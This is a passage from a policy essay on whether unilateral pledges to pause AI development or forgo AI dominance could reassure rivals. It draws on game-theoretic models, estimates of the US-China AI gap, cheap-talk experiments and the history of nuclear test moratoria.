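A promise can therefore change behaviour only in the middle rows, and it needs to have much less effect at 5 than at 2. A government that came to see catastrophe as somewhat worse might start to restrain itself because of a pledge it had previously ignored.

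A large head start creates a different problem, because the laggard can take advantage of the leader's pause. If Δ is 0.2, the leader would win 88% of races in which both made the same choice. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader should then pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard should keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between these two values of C "Subversion". The laggard there already expects the leader to pause, so a more believable pledge from the leader would not help.

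The thresholds vary considerably with the assumptions. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the threshold of 1.6 to 0.8, while reducing the risk from racing from 15% to 5% raises it to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of very bad outcomes, so a government could reasonably choose a different figure.

Raising σ to 0.2 also lowers the 1.6 to just under 0.8. In the equations, σ measures how much luck matters compared with speed. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and concludes that this doubt makes pausing more attractive. That may well be true, but the equations don't show it, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, which means somebody always builds superintelligence.

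For the same reason, the moratorium in the model is closer to slow and careful development than to a lasting ban. If two evenly matched states pause, one still wins and the other loses, and with W = 1 the loser gets nothing. A real halt that left both countries as they were could be more attractive than the model's moratorium, or less attractive if it also gave up the benefits of superintelligence.

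Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as higher, citing opinion polls, warnings from scientists and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023 onwards. This is weak evidence that governments see C rising relative to the prize, because a government can fund a safety institute while still racing, and its estimate of the prize may be rising just as fast. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once, and they expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

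### A promise not to exploit dominance

Patell and Guest come closest to a formal study of a neutrality pledge. In their model, a leading state is certain to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival fears that the leader will then use it to destroy the rival's independence, an act they call trampling.

The leader is either restrained, meaning it gains nothing from trampling, or aggressive. The leader knows its own type, but the rival knows only the probability that the leader is restrained. The leader first sends a signal of some size. The rival sees the signal and either starts a preventive war or waits. If the rival waits, the leader obtains its advantage and decides whether to use it.

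Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side loses 5 in the war. If an aggressive leader tramples its rival, the leader gains 10 and the rival loses 20. If peace continues, both get zero. Without a signal, the rival should attack if it thinks the chance that the leader is aggressive is above 25%, because a 25% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 5, the same as the loss from war.

Sunk costs cannot show that a leader is restrained. A restrained leader would give up at most 5 to prevent the war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 15, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate its rival later. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since delaying them doesn't change who is willing to bear them.

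This result depends on the assumption that only an aggressive leader gains anything from peace beyond avoiding the war. If a restrained leader expected large benefits from decades of friendly trade, and an aggressive one did not care about them, the restrained leader might be willing to give up more. Patell and Guest's payoffs exclude that possibility.

Tying the leader's hands with a penalty for breaking its promise works better. If the penalty is at least 10, the value of the prize, even an aggressive leader does best by keeping its word, so the rival can safely wait. Both kinds of leader make the same promise, so the rival can't tell from it which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know. A deposit that the leader forfeits if it tramples must also be at least 10.

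Tied hands could separate the two kinds of leader only in a rather strange case, where the penalty is at least 15 and an aggressive leader would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up.

Patell and Guest name two further difficulties. The first, the power shift problem, is that a decisive advantage changes the leader's situation so much that its present conduct and incentives may not indicate what it will do later.

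The type shift problem is that a restrained leader may later become aggressive. In the example, a rival that puts the chance of this above 25% should attack even after a sincere promise. The paper's appendix presents this as a way for a tied-hands promise to fail, which is puzzling, because the penalty of 10 for breaking it already deters an aggressive leader. The problem does arise if the new leader values dominance more than anyone expected, since a penalty of 10 will not stop a leader who would gain 30.

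### Ways to make the promise believable

Patell and Guest's boldest proposals would penalize trampling or make it physically harder. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. Because the United States could keep using the chips, they could stay abroad indefinitely, unlike an ordinary deposit, which must eventually be returned and which an aggressive leader could wait to get back before attacking. A dominant United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

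The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked. Rivals would need to know that the restriction was genuine, that nobody could remove it, and that the United States wasn't building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the arsenal to matter. Each side would have an incentive to fool the sensors, either to unlock its own weapons or to keep the enemy's locked. Patell and Guest think a simpler restriction might withstand such deception better, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace.

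A related idea is a mechanism that would cut the power to vital military data centres if it detected an American first strike. It has been compared to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. A false alarm would be far more dangerous with this mechanism than under the Iran agreement.

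Developers could also build limits into the AI systems themselves. They already write specifications describing how a model should behave, and could add a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty. But current training does not guarantee that a model will follow its specification, and anyone who has the weights can remove some safeguards for little money. A model that refused to plan an attack might still invent something useful for one, or help to build a successor without the same limits.

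More ordinary measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress a larger say before any first strike. Even these need careful drafting. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by AI systems, which could be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. Changing the rules for secret weapons programmes could also backfire by leading rivals to expect new weapons.

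Patell and Guest think the United States is currently very unlikely to accept the strongest of these measures, and they don't claim that it should. They also worry that if a country were able to bind itself, adversaries would pressure it to bind itself in other ways.

Most of these remedies need inspection. A rival can't trust the limits on a weapon or AI system without examining it, and must also rule out hidden data centres running unrestricted systems. A credible neutrality pledge would therefore require much of the verification it was supposed to lead to.

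The formal model assumes that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. The rival has less reason to go to war if it has the doubts that Patell and Guest expect of real governments. Suppose it puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 40%, the chance that America would then get it at 50%, and the chance that America would then abuse it at 60%. The chance of all three is 12%, for an expected loss of 2.4, well below the loss of 5 from a war, so the rival should wait even without a pledge. If it instead puts each chance at 80%, the combined chance is 51%, and a pledge would have to cut that by about half for waiting to be the better choice.

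The model leaves out the rival's own AI programme, which may not slow down even if reassurance prevents a war. Suppose the rival could protect itself by racing, but doing so lowered its payoff by 1. It should then race whenever its chance of being trampled is above 5%, so it should still race at 12%.

### What it costs to slow down first

Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese developers will overtake them. But China's position depends partly on American work, because Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which training a small model on 800,000 examples from the most powerful model of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, raised its score on a mathematics test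 from 14.6% to 45.8%.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, combines existing estimates to examine what would happen to Chinese AI if America slowed down. It credits the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of Forethought with working out how America might slow down.

The research group Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, based its estimate on compute instead. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk summarizes that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Besides distillation,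 the ways of following include buying older training data cheaply, reading about techniques that others have shown to work, and theft.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months of lead. If the past relation between compute and capability holds, American companies that gave up half of their compute would lose about three months of their lead. The relation might not hold if AI systems began to speed up AI research, because a small lead could then grow into a large one.

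ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits what developers can use, such as compute or automated AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. In the other, developers keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer safety tests. If they wait six more months, Chinese developers also wait six more months for something to copy, so the true gap between the two countries may stay the same or grow. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this second approach doesn't slow the growth of capabilities.

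Other estimates broadly agree. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, the Hindustan Times reports. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project defends a scenario in which a shortage of compute keeps China three to six months behind through 2028, even though it steals algorithms and finished models.

The gap between American and Chinese models is hard to measure. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the researcher Havard Tveit Ihle found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. ChinaTalk adds two months to the estimated lead because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while. These corrections are about as large as the slowdowns under discussion.

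American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says that its early measures have cut the data that others collect by 90 to 99%, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that such defences, along with tighter controls on renting chips, could widen the gap to nine months. That would give America more room to slow down. But each month of delay would also reduce its lead by more, since a competitor that no longer copies American models isn't slowed when they arrive late.

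Researchers at MIRI, an institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, object that if the leading country stops alone, the one in second place will catch up and carry on. ChinaTalk estimates that after a complete American halt, China would reach the same level in perhaps seven months if it could keep learning from existing models, and in about fourteen if it had to do everything itself. These estimates support MIRI's objection when the halt is long enough, and MIRI thinks that making superintelligence safe may take years. By the same estimates, a six-week delay would end before China caught up.

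AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives a reason to doubt the second half of the objection. It cites a Chinese report that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned distillation from other companies' models partly because copying them would make it hard to ever overtake them. Catching up could therefore be faster than moving ahead. But Chinese laboratories have made important discoveries of their own, and a long American halt would give them time and a reason to make more.

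ChinaTalk and MIRI also disagree about what counts as success. ChinaTalk judges it by whether America would stay ahead. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, in which case it hardly matters who is ahead when it arrives. It proposes a coalition that would control advanced chips, check how members use them, offer supervised computing to countries that join and restrict trade with those that don't. MIRI would want both America and China to join early. A unilateral pledge could at most help start such a coalition.

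### Why an affordable pledge may persuade nobody

If ChinaTalk is right, America would keep its lead through a moderate slowdown. That makes a pledge easier for America to give, but weaker as evidence of its intentions. Even a government determined to dominate its rivals would accept a delay that left it ahead, so rivals should hardly revise their opinion of a government that offers such a delay.

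Holding back finished models could backfire as a signal. To Beijing, it would look much like the campaign against distillation, because it deprives Chinese developers of the same material. Amodei's proposal has a similar weakness, since he wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible while they slow down. China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, an episode of the Trivium China Podcast. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst on the programme, thinks China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

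A slowdown that used up most of the American lead would be much more convincing, but much harder to get anyone to agree to. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. If that is typical, a larger lead will not make officials more willing to give some of it up.

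Their anxiety could be useful, because the information in a signal depends on what its sender thinks it is giving up. If American officials really believe that every month counts, and Beijing knows that they do, even a short delay could be convincing, regardless of how much the United States actually lost by it. It would be less convincing if officials came to accept ChinaTalk's reassurance.

Holding chips abroad would in principle avoid this trade-off, because it burdens a dishonest country heavily and an honest one only slightly. But both sides must trust the host, and a country cannot arrange that through a unilateral announcement.

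## Laboratory and survey experiments on promises and reciprocity

In laboratory experiments, people often believe promises that the speaker can make and break without penalty, even when they know the speaker would gain by lying. In theory, such promises should not persuade them, but in some games speakers keep their promises often enough to justify believing them.

### A single announcement

To test Aumann's objection, Charness recruited 252 students at a university in Barcelona. Each played ten rounds with randomly drawn partners and earned about $10 on average. In the assurance games, two players who cooperated got 90 points each, and two who played safe got 70 each. A player who cooperated alone got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and the partner got 80. Cooperating made sense only if a player was at least 67% confident that the partner would cooperate in the 50-point version, and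 at least 88% confident in the 0-point version.

In some sessions, one player in each pair first marked a slip of paper to show which choice they intended to make. The sender was free to choose differently.

| Treatment | Senders announcing cooperation | Senders keeping their word | Receivers cooperating in response | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, no message | – | – | – | 16% |
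| Assurance game, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Assurance game, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 8% | 2% |

A single announcement raised mutual cooperation in the assurance games from 16% to 86% of pairs, and it worked about as well in the harshest version as in the mildest. Without messages, students chose to cooperate 55 to 60% of the time in the first two rounds, but only 35 to 40% of the time in the last two.

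In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who betrayed a cooperative partner got 120 points instead of 90. Most senders still promised to cooperate, but they kept only seven of their 71 promises. The receivers evidently expected this and cooperated after only six of the promises. Both players cooperated after only one.

Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion that it matters whether the speaker has already decided. In one treatment, senders wrote down their choice before sending the message, and receivers knew they had done so. Senders chose to cooperate in 85 cases and said so in 84 of them. They chose to play safe in 95 cases, but still announced cooperation in 63 of them.

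By these counts, cooperators were only about one and a half times as likely as the others to announce cooperation. Hearing the announcement should have raised a receiver's confidence that the sender would cooperate from 47% to 57%. In this version, trusting the message was worthwhile only if the receiver was at least 86% confident, so receivers who trusted it were, on average, making a mistake.

The averages do not show how much the six groups that played this treatment differed. Two groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating almost entirely, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Charness's most cautious statistical test found no significant difference between these groups and those without messages.

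Aumann was therefore roughly right about speakers who have already decided what to do, while Farrell and Rabin were right about those who have not. This is a reason to make a pledge before plans are final.

### Promises compared with past conduct

Charness's prisoner's dilemma may understate how useful promises are. For *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) ran 13 sessions with 20 people each, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each person played ten rounds of each of three games and never met the same partner twice in a game. In some sessions, one member of each pair told the other what he or she intended to do. In others, one member learned what the other had done in the previous round with a different partner.

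The games were a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game and chicken. In chicken, each player does best by standing firm while the partner gives way, but both do worst if both stand firm. The table shows how often players made the cooperative choice.

| Game | No information | Message from partner | Partner's last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Assurance game | 61% | 84% | 76% |
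| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% |

In the Pittsburgh prisoner's dilemma experiment, a message nearly doubled cooperation. Agranov's survey, *Communication in Games*, cites both this experiment and the Barcelona one as evidence that a bare statement of intent has little or no effect in this game, which understates the Pittsburgh result. The results may differ because betraying the other player gained 10 points in Pittsburgh and 30 in Barcelona. If so, even a small reduction in what a rival could gain by racing might make its promises more reliable.

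Words persuaded people more than past conduct did in the assurance game, probably because players had little reason to lie. A player who meant to play safe got 55 points whatever the partner did, so Aumann's objection hardly applied. In chicken, where players had more reason to mislead each other, seeing the partner's last action produced more cooperation than words did.

Duffy and Feltovich point out that a past action is an ambiguous signal, because the player who took it was also trying to earn points in that round. An AI company's record is ambiguous in the same way. A company that delayed a model last year may have done so to fix a security problem, in which case the delay is weak evidence that it would delay the next one to reassure a competitor.

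### Whether an answer helps

A pledge should reassure people more if it gets a reply, because each side then hears from the other. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared one-way and two-way announcements in an assurance game. Each player earned 1,000 points if both cooperated, nothing for cooperating alone, and 800 for playing safe, whatever the other did. Over the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one of them made an announcement and 90% when both did.

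With one-way messages, the rate had been 65% in the first 11 rounds, so unanswered promises seem to have become somewhat less effective as the game went on. Crawford (1998) concludes in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that two people reassure each other best when both send messages.

Later experiments make this less certain. Ellingsen and Östling report in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that Burton, Loomes and Sefton found the opposite in 2005. In that experiment, which used somewhat different payoffs, both players cooperated 52% of the time with one announcement and only 34% with two.

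Clark, Kay and Sefton found that cooperation depended heavily on the payoffs. When both players sent messages under the payoffs Cooper and colleagues had used, 70% of pairs cooperated. They then changed the payoffs so that a player who meant to play safe would still gain if the partner cooperated, the situation Aumann had in mind. Only 19% of pairs cooperated. Even when both players had announced cooperation, they chose it only half the time, compared with 96% under the old payoffs.

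This result seems to support Aumann, but when Charness used the same payoffs with a written message from one side, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. He could not determine why the results differed. His students may have had different expectations of one another, they may have trusted a handwritten mark more than a message on a screen, or simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret.

The only safe conclusion is that some communication is better than none in an assurance game. An exchange of promises can work much better than a single promise, but it can also work worse.

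Burton, Loomes and Sefton also asked some of their subjects for complete plans. By far the most common plan was to announce cooperation, cooperate if the partner announced it too, and otherwise play safe. These subjects were in effect making conditional pledges, although the available messages contained no conditions.

Ellingsen and Östling offer an explanation for why messages work even when the speaker might be lying. In their model, people doubt that their partner has thought the game through, and a player who expects their partner to choose more or less at random will play safe. Announcing an intention to cooperate reduces that doubt, as long as people slightly prefer honesty when lying gains them nothing.

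If this is the main mechanism, a pledge may have less effect between two governments that each already know the other has studied the race carefully. It could still matter if one government suspected that the other had started racing without thinking its policy through.

### Announcements that favour the speaker

In the games described so far, both players wanted the same outcome. Governments negotiating over AI might want an agreement but disagree about its terms. Economists study this problem with the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players would rather agree than not, but each prefers a different agreement.

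Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* that announcements worked best when only one player made them. Ellingsen and Östling report that pairs coordinated 95% of the time when one player made an announcement, 55% when both did and 48% when neither did. When both players announce their favourite outcomes, they are no closer to agreement. Three rounds of announcements by both players raised the 55% to 63%.

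Crawford reports that the agreement was almost always the one the speaker preferred. A unilateral pledge might therefore settle the terms of an agreement quickly, but a rival that foresaw this could ignore the pledge to avoid conceding the terms. China Daily's complaint that Amodei's proposal was self-serving is consistent with such a reaction.

A proposal from outside might avoid the problem if it treats both sides equally. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, who did not let the players talk but publicly suggested an outcome. When the suggestion was efficient and treated the players alike, they coordinated on it 98% of the time, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When it was unfair, they followed it only 16% of the time.

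In Agranov's experiment on assurance games, messages were highly effective when both players gained equally from cooperating, but did little when only one stood to gain. A pledge may likewise do little to win a trailing country's cooperation if cooperating means staying behind, even when the country believes the pledge.

### Several competitors

Experimental markets are a closer match for AI companies, because sellers would all earn more if they competed less, but each can profit by undercutting the rest. Agranov reports that when sellers can only announce their future prices, the effect is small and usually temporary, but prices and profits rise when they can talk freely. In an experiment by Harrington and colleagues, announcements raised prices only when there were two sellers with equal costs, while free discussion also raised them with more sellers and with unequal costs.

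This is discouraging for a lone company that announces a delay and hopes that several unequal competitors will follow. Free discussion works better, but antitrust law would make it hard for real companies to arrange.

Similar problems appear in public-goods games, where a group has to pay for something that benefits everyone, but each player does best by letting others pay. In an experiment Agranov cites, one member suggested how much everyone should contribute, and this raised contributions only temporarily. Face-to-face conversation has a much stronger effect, though in one study that effect disappeared when members differed both in their wealth and in how much they benefited.

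A group is easier to keep together when no member gains by defecting while the rest make an effort, but one laggard can still spoil the result. Ellingsen and Östling quote a review by Camerer and Weber, who found that large groups could succeed despite this risk, but only if every member sent a message and everyone knew what the others had said. One company's pledge falls well short of that, since only one member has sent a message.

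Governments have tried a more formal version of this in climate policy, where each country pledges its own target and the others review it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the idea in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. Review affected the players' targets and pledges more than the money they contributed. Where contributions did rise, the increase was fairly small, so the pledges made the process look more successful than it was.

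### Promises about conduct that nobody can see

Trust games have much the same structure as a neutrality pledge. Agranov describes one by Charness and Dufwenberg in which the first player decides whether to enter a partnership, and the second then decides whether to do their part. The second player earns more by shirking. Chance can spoil the result even if the second player does their part, so a first player who gets a bad result cannot tell whether the other shirked.

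When second players could write whatever they liked, their messages made first players somewhat more willing to enter. In a later version, second players could send only a ready-made promise to do their part, and this did not make first players more willing to enter. The ready-made wording alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the students in Barcelona responded strongly to a form with a single choice on it. But in the assurance game, a sender did best by keeping the promise if the receiver believed it, while in the trust game the second player had a reason to break it.

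This suggests that a neutrality pledge in standard diplomatic language would have little effect. A government might do better to explain its reasons in detail, though free-form messages had only a modest effect even with a few dollars at stake.

### Series of concessions, and mistakes

Psychologists tested Osgood's strategy of small announced concessions in laboratory games from the 1960s onwards. Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues did much of this work in the 1970s and 1980s, often using a simulated partner that followed a fixed programme of moves. They found that announcing cooperative intentions increased cooperation and that repeated conciliatory acts built trust. A partner that kept its ability to retaliate was also less likely to be exploited.

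These results support the main parts of Osgood's strategy. However, the subjects learned to trust a simulated partner that the experimenters had programmed to keep its promises, so the results cannot show how often a real partner would fake the early concessions.

Cooperation also has to survive errors. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. The partner saw the resulting move but not the intended one. People cooperated considerably more when the payoffs made lasting cooperation possible. The successful strategies in those games were lenient, meaning that they did not involve retaliating after a single defection, and many also included attempts to return to cooperation after retaliating.

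This is encouraging for states that might mistake an innocent data centre for a secret project. But in the experiment, players knew when the computer had reversed their choice and could understand why their partner retaliated. When an intelligence agency misreads a satellite photograph, the accused government may not know what it is suspected of and may see the retaliation as unprovoked.

### From students to governments

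Experiments that ask people about promises between states come closer to the real question, though participants still bear none of the consequences. Patell and Guest cite Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) for the finding that a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more credible. They suggest that foreign governments may be more willing to believe a state with a good record, and may also expect it to keep its word to protect its reputation. Either way, a pledge is least credible when a rival already thinks the state making it is aggressive, which is when reassurance would be most useful.

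The sums in the laboratory were small. Ninety points in Barcelona were worth about 60 cents, and someone who wrongly trusted a partner lost less than that and got a new partner minutes later. A government that wrongly trusted a rival might not get another chance. But governments also deal with the same few rivals for decades, which could make them more careful about breaking promises than anonymous students are. It is hard to know which difference matters more.

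The students also knew which game they were playing, which Washington and Beijing do not. This matters because in Barcelona the same kind of message that worked so well in the assurance games had almost no effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

Even where promises worked, the players only had to choose cooperation once more. Players in the message experiments never had to decide whether to let a partner inspect something valuable, so the high rates of cooperation apply to believing and matching a pledge, not to accepting verification.

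## Arms control pledges that were followed by verified treaties

Governments have had to decide whether to let a rival's inspectors in, a choice the students in these experiments did not face. Unilateral pledges came before verified treaties on nuclear testing, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons. The history of nuclear testing is the longest of the three and includes pledges that failed.

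### The test moratorium of 1958

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). People around the world came to fear the fallout, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests. President Eisenhower (1958), in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, called this peculiar. Moscow had just finished an exceptionally intense series, and it had kept the right to resume if the United States carried out tests it had announced long before, which the United States then did. Eisenhower had good reason to be sceptical, because a government gives up little by pausing when it has just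 finished testing.

But the Soviet announcement also put Washington under political pressure. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev to have experts study how to verify a ban. The experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious event called for an inspection.

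The day after the experts finished meeting in Geneva, Eisenhower (1958) pledged in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. As part of an agreement, the United States would then renew the suspension each year, as long as an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress.

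All three countries hurried to test in September and October. The Soviet Union then tested twice more after negotiations opened on 31 October. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that this freed the United States from its offer, but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped testing. If the United States had answered each Soviet test with one of its own, the moratorium might have ended within two weeks.

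The American commitment ran out at the end of 1959, after a two-month extension. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) promised only to announce any new tests in advance. TIME reported that the Soviet Union had said it would not test until another country did. France, an American ally that had never joined the moratorium, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. This gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume testing, but it waited another eighteen months.

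### What rivals could not see

Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests, but not all of its underground ones. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* from December 1959 records that Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told senior American officials there was no evidence that the Soviet Union was testing underground. They still worried, partly about decoupling, which means exploding a bomb inside a large cavity to muffle the shock. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, estimated that a big enough hole would cost $20–50 million and asked whether anyone really believed the Soviets would go to such trouble. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, thought the uncertainty might even help deter cheating, since Moscow could not know exactly what American instruments would detect.

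Some of these officials also feared that the moratorium was weakening their bargaining position. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked why the United States didn't simply declare that it would not test in the atmosphere. Herter replied that it should get an inspection system in return for such a declaration. Gordon Gray, an assistant to the president, foresaw an "uncontrolled moratorium" that political pressure would never let the United States end. It might then have to accept the best inspection system it could negotiate. If Gray was right, halting tests before reaching an agreement made it harder for the United States to get good verification, because the Soviet Union already had the halt without admitting any inspectors.

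Meanwhile, American scientists were running experiments at the edge of what the moratorium allowed. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes 35 that began in January 1960 at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. A smaller number took place in Nevada. The scientists wanted to know whether an accident could set off warheads already in the stockpile, so they detonated the conventional explosive around much less nuclear material than a bomb contains. The largest nuclear energy release was equivalent to less than half a pound of explosive. Eisenhower approved the series on the understanding that these were not weapon tests, and few people outside the laboratory noticed them until Kistiakowsky published a memoir in 1976.

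That reading of the pledge was probably reasonable. But American officials decided on it alone and in secret, and a suspicious Soviet government might have read the pledge differently if it had found out. A treaty would have had to define how small an explosion counts as a test. The Carter administration spent a long time on the same question while negotiating over a complete ban in the late 1970s.

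Thorn and Westervelt also mention that less than a year into the moratorium, much of the laboratory's testing staff had moved to other work. A country that means to keep its pledge loses some of its ability to resume testing, while one that expects to break it can stay ready, as the Soviet Union did.

### The collapse of 1961

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. A US intelligence assessment from the following week, the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), attributed the decision to military pressure for new tests, particularly for antimissile defences, and to the crisis over West Berlin. It judged that Moscow had decided in late July, after preparing its test sites for many months, and that Soviet leaders had earlier held back because they expected the United States to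 resume first and take the blame.

On 5 September 1961, President Kennedy ordered the resumption of underground nuclear tests in response to Soviet testing (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

For almost three years, the rivals had matched each other's restraint without agreeing on verification. They came closest in the spring of 1960, when they had only to settle the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where their leaders might have settled both points failed for political reasons that better sensors would not have changed.

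### Kennedy's announcement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

The negotiations on a complete ban stalled over how many inspections each country would accept. The United States had usually sought 20 a year on Soviet territory, but it lowered that to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5. At the end of 1962 Khrushchev was open to 2 or 3. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe in their model of arms control.

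On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He also announced high-level talks in Moscow on a complete test ban, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. In an extract quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), he called his declaration "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help to achieve one.

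Negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The dispute over inspectors ended because the treaty left out underground tests, which would have required them. According to the nuclear security organisation NTI, the treaty has no international verification and each party relies on its own national technical means, so it is only weakly verified. Underground testing became routine, and China and France continued to test in the atmosphere (France until its 1974 statements, which the International Court of Justice held to be binding).

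The treaty came only eight weeks after the pledge, but it is hard to tell how much the pledge contributed. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt, but he was praising the whole speech, and he said this the day after the initialling, when he had every reason to be gracious. Burr and Montford also credit secret messages between the leaders.

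The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had tested only underground since November 1962. It had proposed the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until late spring 1963, when he had new reasons to reconsider. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and, in Harriman's view, wanted to isolate it. Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, and Kennedy wanted to put pressure on the Chinese bomb project. The pledge may have shown that Kennedy was serious when Khrushchev was already inclined to listen.

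### Gorbachev's moratorium and the seismometers

In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused. It argued, as Eisenhower had, that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests. It added that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and that nobody could verify a halt to underground tests.

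Gorbachev extended his moratorium on nuclear testing several times but failed to get the United States to match it. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the moratorium, and he ended it in February 1987, after the first American test of that year.

But the moratorium made it possible for American scientists to take seismic readings on Soviet soil, which Khrushchev had always resisted. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet site. They could now measure how well the local rock carried vibrations, which affects how small an explosion a distant station can detect. When Soviet testing resumed, the authorities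 had them switch off their instruments during the explosions.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each allowed the other's specialists to measure an explosion at its test site. Two years later they agreed on detailed rules for such measurements, which let them bring into force a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. The scientists had made foreign instruments on Soviet soil seem more normal. However, Reagan had been asking for on-site measurements since before the Soviet moratorium, so American persistence also contributed to the later agreement.

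### The halts of the 1990s and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

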